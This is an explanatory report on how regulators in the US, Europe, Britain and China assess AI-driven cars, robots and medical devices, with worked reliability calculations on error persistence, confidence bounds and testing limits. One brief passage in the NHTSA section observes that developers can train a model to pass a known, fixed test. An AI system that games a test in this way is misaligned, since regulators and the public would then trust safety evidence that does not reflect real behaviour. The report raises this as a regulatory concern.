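| UN regulation on automated driving (January 2026 draft) | Each country, under its own system | None | Required |
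| Great Britain | The government | None | Expected for trials |
| China, pilot scheme | The industry ministry | None | Test results and a safety assessment |

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterward. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but do not specify how well software must drive, so a car could meet them all and still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and some states, such as California, require a permit for driverless cars.

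The federal proposals of 2026 would remove some equipment rules and add the first tests of driving. In June, NHTSA proposed no longer requiring brake pedals in driverless vehicles. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison says the agency would keep the same performance requirements and remove only design restrictions, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Until the rules change, a company whose vehicles lack required equipment needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received one in the summer, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complies with the standards, as Techdirt reports.

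NHTSA also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with objective and repeatable tests for each. It will first ask for public comment, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. That goal is reasonable for brakes but a problem for learned models, because developers can train a model to pass a known test. If the test dummy always crosses at the same speed under the same streetlight, passing is poor evidence that the car will avoid other pedestrians. NHTSA could vary the scenes unpredictably, but then manufacturers could not be certain that their cars would pass.

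### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

In Europe, a vehicle needs official approval before it can be sold. In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer, accelerate and brake in city traffic while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible. According to Electrek (2026), UN Regulation 171, which covers such driver assistance, requires measures against overreliance, reports of safety-critical incidents, and a performance report at least once a year.

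Tesla's system went beyond the existing rules. According to the Finnish authority Traficom, those rules already allowed hands-free driving on motorways but required other systems to keep the driver's hands on the wheel. Tesla's system can also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. The Dutch authority RDW therefore approved it under Article 39 of the EU's approval law, an exemption for new technology. Such an approval first applies in one country, and others can choose to accept it. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Nearly a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval by late November, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says that an EU vote is possible on December 15.

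The RDW spent more than 18 months on its assessment. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it carried out over 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with the system in Europe. It compared Tesla's test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked the system. This is fairer than a comparison with the average car, which is older and has fewer safety features. But if trained test drivers supervised the system while ordinary owners drove the other cars, the drivers could account for some of the difference in safety. In April the RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it described the system as at least as safe as the others.

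Outsiders can't check either statement, because the RDW has not published the underlying figures. It says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports the claimed safety benefit. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval. The RDW denied that the data had misled it. Its own tests make that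 denial more credible, but publishing the comparison would settle much more of the dispute.

Regulators also objected to a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026). Germany offered to support the system if Tesla renamed it and capped the excess at 10%. Tesla made both changes, and the RDW approved them in November, when the product became Tesla Assisted Driving. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) reports that the RDW decided its original approval still applied without amendment. That seems sensible for a speed cap, whose effects are easy to predict. If Tesla retrained the driving network, the RDW would have to find out what else had changed before it could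 decide whether the approval still applied.

### Rules for cars that drive themselves

Under Tesla's approval, a human driver remains in charge. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU introduced separate rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and initially limited approvals to small production series. These rules include a rare numerical limit, an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, this is one death per 500 million kilometers. The limit is fixed and based on the record of human drivers, using current accident data for European cars, trucks and buses. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

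A United Nations working group approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026. The draft replaces prescriptive hardware requirements, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, show that it manages safety throughout the company, and report on the vehicles in service. Automated driving would be compared with a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, but it is harder to measure because accident statistics do not include how careful people were.

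Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorization. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027 and to allow some commercial pilots before then. Wayve, a British company whose cars drive with a single learned model, planned robotaxi trials in London for 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

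China approves each model of automated car separately and for limited conditions. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two car models that can drive themselves on designated roads, one in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. China also has the most direct rule on software updates. Since 2021, manufacturers have needed approval before using one to add or change automated driving functions.

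### When records leave out the type of failure

Regulators increasingly rely on data from cars already on the road, and the amount of detail in that data can change their conclusions. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad of City St George's, University of London, calculated the effect of recording that a safety system failed but not how it failed.

One example is a monitor that checks each movement the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). Telling these failures apart requires a detailed log, because a coarse log only counts failures without recording their type.

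The researchers used a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor begins with a few beliefs that the evidence can support, here 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target of about one failure in 9 billion decisions. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the monitor's record:

confidence = aG / (aG + (1 − a)B),

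where a is the initial confidence, G is the lowest probability of the record for a monitor that meets the target, and B is the highest probability of the record for a monitor that is worse than the claimed limit. With a = 0.9, reaching 95% confidence requires G to be at least 2.1 times B.

The two logs lead to the same result if the monitor never fails, but not after a failure. If the monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, restoring 95% confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions with the coarse log and about 10 trillion with the detailed log. If 40,000 cars each drove for an hour a day and their monitors made ten decisions a second, they would reach the first total in about a week and the second in 19 years.

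The coarse log contains less information but leads to a more reassuring result. A monitor that meets its target might almost never intervene needlessly, so even one needless intervention is strong evidence against it. This evidence is lost in the coarse log, because the failure could have been of the more common type. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor *never* makes one type of mistake, G falls to zero and further driving cannot restore confidence. When the types are unknown, the researchers recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

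These are worst-case results, and an assessor with stronger evidence about the monitor would need less driving. The targets are illustrative and have no established link to crashes per hour. The main calculation treats decisions as independent, although road conditions change slowly. In another example, the researchers allowed for doubt about independence. Confidence then rose at first with failure-free driving but eventually fell toward zero, because even a bad monitor can go a long time without failing on easy roads.

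The RDW's public figures are similarly coarse. In June it reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident or say how often drivers had to intervene. The RDW should know more, since it now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

### What compliance leaves unproved

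Compliance with the standards is good evidence that a company looked for hazards systematically and tested the ones it found. European approval adds an independent check. Neither shows how often the car will fail dangerously, especially in situations nobody thought to test.

The distances are too short to show a low rate of deaths. Dutch roads have very roughly one death per 200 million kilometers. At that rate, cars would have about an 89% chance of covering 24 million kilometers without a death, so the absence of deaths over that distance barely distinguishes a safe system from an average one. The 1.8 million kilometers in the RDW's assessment are even weaker evidence about deaths. Minor collisions and emergency braking are more common and so easier to compare, but a regulator who uses them has to assume that they predict serious crashes.

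Data from supervised cars measures the driver and the software together. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian the model failed to detect, the record may show no crash. A company that wants to remove the driver has to show how the car would have behaved without the driver's intervention.

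## Approval rules for robots and medical devices

Manufacturers in the United States and Europe can usually sell a factory robot without an outside review if they take responsibility for its safety, but software that calculates insulin doses needs such a review in both places. Robot rules mainly limit what the machine can physically do, while medical rules require evidence for one stated use. Both approaches are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because nobody can list everything it might do.

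### Fences, speed limits and force limits

For decades, factories protected people from robots by keeping them apart. A welding robot worked behind a fence, and opening the gate stopped it. A programming mistake might ruin a car door, but it rarely hurt anyone. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* explains that engineers designed traditional automation around predictable motion in controlled zones.

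The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. One part is for manufacturers and the other is for integrators, the companies that install a robot and fit it with a gripper and a task. An integrator who wants people to work beside the robot can replace the fence with a minimum distance:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's travel in that time + allowance for sensor error.

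Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot arm that is approaching at 1 m/s, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 m in that time. The arm covers 0.1 m while reacting and about 0.2 m while braking. The arm must therefore begin reacting by the time the distance between them falls to 1.1 m plus the allowance.

The integrator can also let the arm touch people but limit how hard it presses. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, lists limits for each part of the body, based largely on research into pain. The limit for sustained pressure is 140 newtons on the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face.

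Both methods work regardless of which software chose the movement. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) wrongly detects a cup where a person is standing, separate safety electronics can still stop the arm or limit its force. UL Solutions assesses collaborative robots against SIL 2 and PL d, the corresponding level in the machinery standard ISO 13849. These targets apply to the stopping function, and no such target applies to the VLA itself.

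The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 keeps this approach and makes it more explicit. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, it clarifies the functional safety requirements and divides robots into two classes. It also describes how to measure the maximum force of robots in Class I, the smaller and weaker class, and covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision brings the rules for working alongside people into the main standard.

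The equipment maker IDEC notes that the revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change matters because an integrator can only judge a robot's safety together with its tool and its task. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous when it holds a knife.

### Robots that take open-ended instructions

An integrator has to know what a robot will be used for to assess the application. When a worker tells a VLA-controlled robot to "clear the bench", it might pick up a sponge, a scalpel or an open bottle of solvent. Force limits are based on blunt contact, but a scalpel pushed into a person with 140 newtons of force would cause a stab wound.

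The integrator could restrict the robot to an approved list of objects, or assume that it always holds the most dangerous object and keep it far from people. Either would reduce the flexibility that the customer paid for. A minimum distance protects people better than a force limit does when the object is unknown, but it is useless for a robot that has to hand tools to people.

ISO 10218 does not cover robots in homes. The part for manufacturers does not apply where the public has access, which rules out service robots and consumer products, according to its ISO scope. The part for integrators has a similar exclusion (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 covers robots for homes and shops, and a new edition has reached the ISO final draft stage. That draft bases its requirements partly on the conditions in which a robot and a person may touch.

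Humanoid robots raise a further problem because many safety systems work by cutting the power. A fixed arm then locks its brakes and stays in place, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, existing standards don't cover this hazard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, ISO 10218 excludes the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial sites.

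The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is at the ISO committee draft stage. Novanta, a components supplier involved in the work, says the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The standard will cover only industrial settings. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that current standards also overlook untrained users, who will be the typical users in a home.

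China already has a complete national standard for humanoid robots, according to the trade site Robot Today. The site says the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American rules certify the workspace. A certificate for intelligence stays valid when the robot changes jobs, but it has the weakness of any general benchmark, because the robot has not been tested in the room where it will work.

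### AI inside the safety function

In the examples so far, the learned model is outside the safety function. A designer may also put one inside, such as a model that recognizes a hand near a saw blade in camera images and stops the saw. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers advice on such designs but sets no requirements.

The report grades how a system uses AI. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function. At level B, developers use AI only as a tool while building that function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it, and at level D, the designers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it cannot. The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to compensate for what cannot be checked with those standards, and no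 known methods are adequate for Class III.

A small network trained only to recognize hands could plausibly be in Class II. A general-purpose vision-language model would probably be in Class III today, because its developers cannot specify or check its behavior well enough for Class II.

Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose a robot's emergency stop fails on one demand in 1,000. If the stop is needed once a year under the old control program, it fails about once in 1,000 years. If a language model takes over the planning and sends the arm toward people once a week, the stop fails about once in 19 years (1,000 ÷ 52). These failures are about 50 times more frequent because the stop is needed more often, even though it is as reliable on each demand as before.

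ISO and IEC designed the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and worked examples. The requirements matter most because a certifier can check a product against them, which is hard to do with guidance.

### Europe's machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess the exceptions, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

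The regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety decisions and must keep that data for a year.

The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. If it doesn't, many frozen models would not need outside assessment, even though most of their unpredictability comes from the original training. The "defined task" requirement is also hard to reconcile with a robot marketed as accepting any instruction.

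### The EU AI Act after its amendment

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply to stand-alone uses listed in the act from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason for the delay.

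AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product needs a third-party assessment under its own sector's law. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Functions that only assist users or improve performance are exempt unless their failure would create such a danger. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the exemption as covering functions whose failure poses no risk to health or safety.

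A VLA that moves a robot arm is a safety component because its failure could break someone's wrist, even though its purpose is automation. But an ordinary robot arm needs no third-party assessment, so the VLA may not meet the second condition. It would then be exempt from the high-risk duties, while the hand detector on a saw could be subject to all of them. This exemption is defensible if an independent safety function contains the VLA's mistakes, but much less so for a robot carrying boiling water.

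The act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figure for accuracy. Manufacturers must also monitor these systems after sale and report serious incidents.

The amendment exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. It instead requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then need one assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP, a French organization for workplace safety. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, but the Commission can waive duties that duplicate equally strict medical rules. The law firm DLA Piper considers this option relevant to toys and lifts as well.

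If a company lawfully sells one unit of an AI system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic device launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting them. Regulators may well count retraining as a significant change, which would give the company a reason to delay an update that would make the device safer.

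### Risk management for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, which describes how to manage risk but does not set acceptable risk levels. For an insulin pump, the manufacturer would list hazards such as an overdose, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with its own limits. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, then add protection such as a dose limit, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. It also has to keep checking its estimates against experience after the pump goes on sale.

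IEC 62304 classifies medical device software by the harm it could cause. Class A software cannot cause injury, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause serious injury or death. To choose the class, developers assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of failure. A language model that hallucinates in 4% of its answers therefore gets the same class as one that hallucinates in 0.04%, but protection outside the software, such as a separate circuit that blocks large doses, can lower the class.

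When a manufacturer uses software it did not develop, the standard also requires it to state what it needs from that software and to review any published list of the software's known faults. Such lists exist for ordinary operating systems, but there is no comparable list for a language model, because its faults are not separate defects that someone can number and fix.

### What the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. Most devices that need a review use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The FDA sets no general limit on failure rates in any of these routes.

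Learned models change often, and reviewing each change anew would be slow. A manufacturer can therefore ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Changes that stay within the plan need no new 510(k), according to a 2025 FDA clearance letter. In a January 2025 draft guidance that covers AI-enabled devices more broadly, the FDA asks manufacturers about their data, how their devices perform in different groups of patients, and how they monitor the devices after sale.

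On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The paper is not yet guidance. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it proposes rating each function on two scales: how strongly the function directs a person or acts by itself, and how serious a wrong output would be. The first scale runs from giving a health risk score to prescribing medication autonomously (Crowell, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). A function for patients may need tighter controls than one for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot an error (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

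The range of possible questions and answers is too large to test fully, so the FDA suggests assessing competence, roughly as examiners and supervisors assess doctors. Examiners can infer a lot from a few questions, because a doctor who answers difficult questions about kidney failure will almost certainly know that a child needs a smaller dose than an adult. This inference is less reliable for language models, which can pass a difficult exam and still make an elementary mistake.

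Device makers often can't see the training data of the models they license. MedTech Dive reports another proposal to help with this, in which developers of foundation models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files on their models. The agency could consult these files when it reviews a device.

The most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists ways to do this monitoring, including repeating the original benchmarks, watching for gradual changes in performance, and having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Such reviews find common errors quickly but rare ones very slowly. If a device holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000, it gives dangerous advice about once every ten days.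 Clinicians who read 1% of the conversations would see one such case about every 1,000 days.

The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is true of the model itself, which a hospital cannot inspect. But the hospital chooses where to use the tool, and only the hospital can notice that its patients differ from those in the developer's tests.

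### Whether regulators have authorized a generative device

When the FDA published the discussion paper, it had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but none with generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive afterward. A June 2026 announcement by the company UpDoc appears to contradict this. UpDoc describes its product as the first cleared device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The FDA had cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

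The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model, which helps reconcile the two statements. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting them. The patient reports blood sugar by voice or text to a "Conversation Service", and the software calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. A database entry from Innolitics shows that the FDA legally classifies UpDoc as a lung-function calculator, a category that also includes rule-based insulin software for hospitals.

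The FDA based its decision on software documentation and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The summary lists no clinical studies. UpDoc's change plan requires every future version to pass all of its tests and keep the dosing deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The clearance is therefore good evidence that a company can include a language model in a dosing product without having it calculate the dose, but not that the FDA would let a language model choose a dose.

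The conversation can still cause a dosing error. If a patient says "one fourteen" and the software records 140, the calculation will be done correctly but with the wrong number. The change plan addresses part of this problem by requiring data from any new input method to match manually entered values exactly.

The table separates products by who acts on the output.

| Product | Output | Who acts | US status |
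|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities on X-rays | Clinician | Cleared, September 2026 |
| Cognita CXR and Harrison.ai | Draft radiology reports | Clinician | Breakthrough designation only |
| UpDoc | Conversation and a rule-based insulin dose | Patient, under a clinician's plan | Cleared, December 2025 |
| Limbic | Therapy by phone | Patient | In a pilot, without prior authorization |
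| SmartAdjust | Automatic changes to insulin delivery | The device | Cleared, not generative |

DeepHealth's software is built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), but it marks places on an image and does not write text. A radiologist can look at each mark and disagree. Hall (2026) writes in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that the software is reportedly among the first of its kind to be cleared. Its clearance shows that the FDA will accept a foundation model when the output is narrow enough to test like any other detector's.

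A draft report is harder to check because it can contain a fluent sentence about something that isn't in the image. The FDA has given breakthrough designations to products that write such drafts. A designation gives the company faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers, but not permission to sell the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that the company received one in November. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports preliminary data from Cognita showing that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently. A radiologist who reads faster may also check less.

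*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) reports that Limbic's voice agent, which provides cognitive behavioral therapy, was selected for an FDA pilot called TEMPO. The pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without the authorization usually required before sale. It is an early test of the trade-off in the discussion paper.

None of the generative products in the table acts on a patient's body by itself. The device that does is SmartAdjust, the controller described in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the pump maker Insulet. It only adjusts insulin according to glucose readings, and it belongs to a category of automated controllers for which the FDA wrote specific rules.

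Europe has gone further in certifying AI that advises clinicians. Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant from a German company, answers doctors' questions from a database of medical documents. The company says a notified body certified the assistant in 2025 as a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. European law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest class, so outsiders know much less about the basis for this decision than about the FDA's decision on UpDoc.

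### Comparing the two sectors

| | Robots and other machinery | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | Often 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for a robot's safety functions, none for the model | No general target; the manufacturer sets its own limits |
| Human oversight | People can stop the machine | A clinician usually reviews the output or sets its limits |
| Updates | No approval in the US; a new assessment in the EU after a substantial modification | A new review for significant changes, unless the FDA approved them in a change plan |
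| Reports after sale | In the US, no duty specific to robots; in the EU, manufacturers must report risks they find, with AI incident rules due by August 2028 | Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries |

Robot makers can have a numerical target because force and distance are easy to measure, and a simple circuit can limit either. A circuit can cap an insulin pump's dose in the same way. Medical advice has no comparable quantity for a circuit to limit, so the safety of an advisory device depends on whether the clinician notices errors, which is much harder to express as a rate.

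Medicine has a better system than robotics for learning from failures. In the US, a medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused, while a robot maker has no equivalent duty. Employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work, but near misses can go unrecorded. Without those records, a regulator cannot tell whether a new version of an AI model made them more common.

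## From errors per decision to failures per hour

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 1% of them are wrong, it makes 360 errors an hour, or one every ten seconds. To compare a model with a safety target, an engineer has to work out how many of those errors create a hazard.

### A worked case

For the car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, suppose that 1% of its model's outputs contain this false detection. The numbers here are only illustrative, and a carmaker would have to measure the real ones.

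Errors in a control loop come in runs. If the output after a wrong one is also wrong half the time, the 360 errors form 180 separate runs.

Later decisions correct most of these runs. Braking for a tenth of a second hardly slows the car. If the braking becomes dangerous only after five wrong outputs in a row, one run in 16 (0.5⁴) lasts that long, which leaves about 11 dangerous runs an hour.

The car's software also catches some errors by cancelling the braking unless the radar confirms that something is there. If the radar wrongly confirms one false pedestrian in 100, the car brakes hard for no reason 0.11 times an hour. The last factor is exposure, because hard braking is a hazard only when another vehicle is close behind, say 10% of the time. The result is 0.011 dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 89 hours.

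The general formula is

dangerous failures per hour = N × p × (1 − r) × r^(k − 1) × u × e,

where N is the number of decisions per hour, p is the error rate, r is the chance that another error follows an error, k is the number of errors in a row that makes the machine dangerous, u is the share of these runs that detection misses, and e is the exposure.

A tenfold reduction in the error rate, the exposure or the share of false pedestrians that the radar misses cuts failures per hour by a factor of ten. Persistence can matter far more. The table changes only r and keeps the error rate at 1%.

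| Chance that another error follows | Runs per hour | Runs of five or more per hour | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 356 | 0.0000036 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 324 | 0.032 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 180 | 11 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 36 | 24 | 0.024 |
| 99% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.0035 |

If the errors were independent, the car would have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the strictest limit for car electronics. At 50%, a car with the same error rate would exceed that limit by a factor of about a million. The percentage of wrong outputs is therefore almost useless for predicting this hazard unless developers also measure how long errors last.

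Higher persistence can also lower the rate of dangerous failures. The rate falls as persistence rises from 90% to 99%, because the same number of errors forms fewer, longer runs. Each failure is probably worse, though, since the average run at 99% lasts ten seconds, long enough to stop the car in its lane.

In some machines, a single wrong output can cause a failure, such as a robot dropping a kettle. Multiplying the error rate by the number of decisions overstates how often these machines fail when errors cluster, because several errors can be part of the same failure. For machines that can tolerate brief errors, treating clustered errors as independent greatly understates the failure rate.

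### Why errors are not independent

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. One is that a machine's surroundings change gradually. Another is that conditions can get steadily harder, as when a plane flies into a storm. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. This can happen to a language model that plans for a robot if the model reads its own earlier steps. If it wrongly records that the robot has picked up a cup, it will plan the next steps as though the robot were holding the cup.

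The same problem affects detection. The radar in the example has to catch the camera model's errors, but the conditions that cause those errors may be difficult for the radar too. If the radar wrongly confirms one false pedestrian in 100 on average but one in ten under a steel bridge, and the camera model makes most of its errors under bridges, the dangerous failure rate is nearly ten times higher than the rate calculated from the average. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about separately written programs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

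In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much the estimated failure rate depends on assuming independence. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻², a million times higher. Two general-purpose models trained on much of the same internet text and images are unlikely to fail more independently than programs written by separate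 teams. A second model may still improve safety, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the improvement is very hard to quantify.

Engineers can deal with part of the problem by estimating a separate failure rate for each driving situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes. Suppose a car has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour in dry weather and 10⁻³ in heavy rain, and spends 1% of its time in heavy rain. Its overall rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and heavy rain accounts for 91% of it, so more testing on dry roads would barely improve the estimate. The method requires a complete list of the situations that matter and knowledge of how often each occurs.

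### The rule of three

An engineer can avoid estimating all these factors by running the complete machine and counting its dangerous failures. Even if the test produces none, the machine's true failure rate could still be surprisingly high.

If a machine has a constant dangerous failure rate λ, its chance of completing T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test this long would have only a 5% chance of ending without a failure:

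e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

If a machine runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its dangerous failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one failure in 333 hours. Lowering it to 10⁻⁸ per hour would take about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine running day and night. If the machine failed dangerously once during the test, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the test would have to run more than 50% longer to reach the same bound.

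The result means that a machine with a higher failure rate would probably have failed during the test, not that this machine has a 95% probability of being safe enough. The calculation assumes that the machine never changes, that test conditions match normal use, and that someone notices every dangerous failure.

The rule also applies to individual demands. If an emergency stop works 3,000 times in a row in realistic tests, the upper bound on its probability of failure on demand is 0.1%. A laboratory can run that many tests in a few weeks. Machines that act rarely are therefore much easier to test than machines that act continuously. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during ten hours of operation must be no more than one in a billion. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years of testing, while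 one that receives a single input a day needs about 16 months.

### The case against proof by testing

Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote about flight computers. A computer that just met the same one-in-a-billion requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. At ten inputs a second, the software could fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs, assuming every failure was dangerous.

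Steady improvement is a weak basis for extrapolation, because developers find the common errors first and their progress on those is little evidence about the rare ones. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing the first six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Extrapolating from a driving model's error rate over successive versions has the same weakness.

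Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no earlier knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for some time without failing. Using Bayes' theorem, they found that

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t),

where T is the number of hours already completed. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of completing another 1,000. Suppose a hospital buys 100 robots on the strength of a 1,000-hour test and runs each for ten hours a day. Together they complete 1,000 hours on the first day, so by this reasoning there is an even chance that at least one fails before the day ends.

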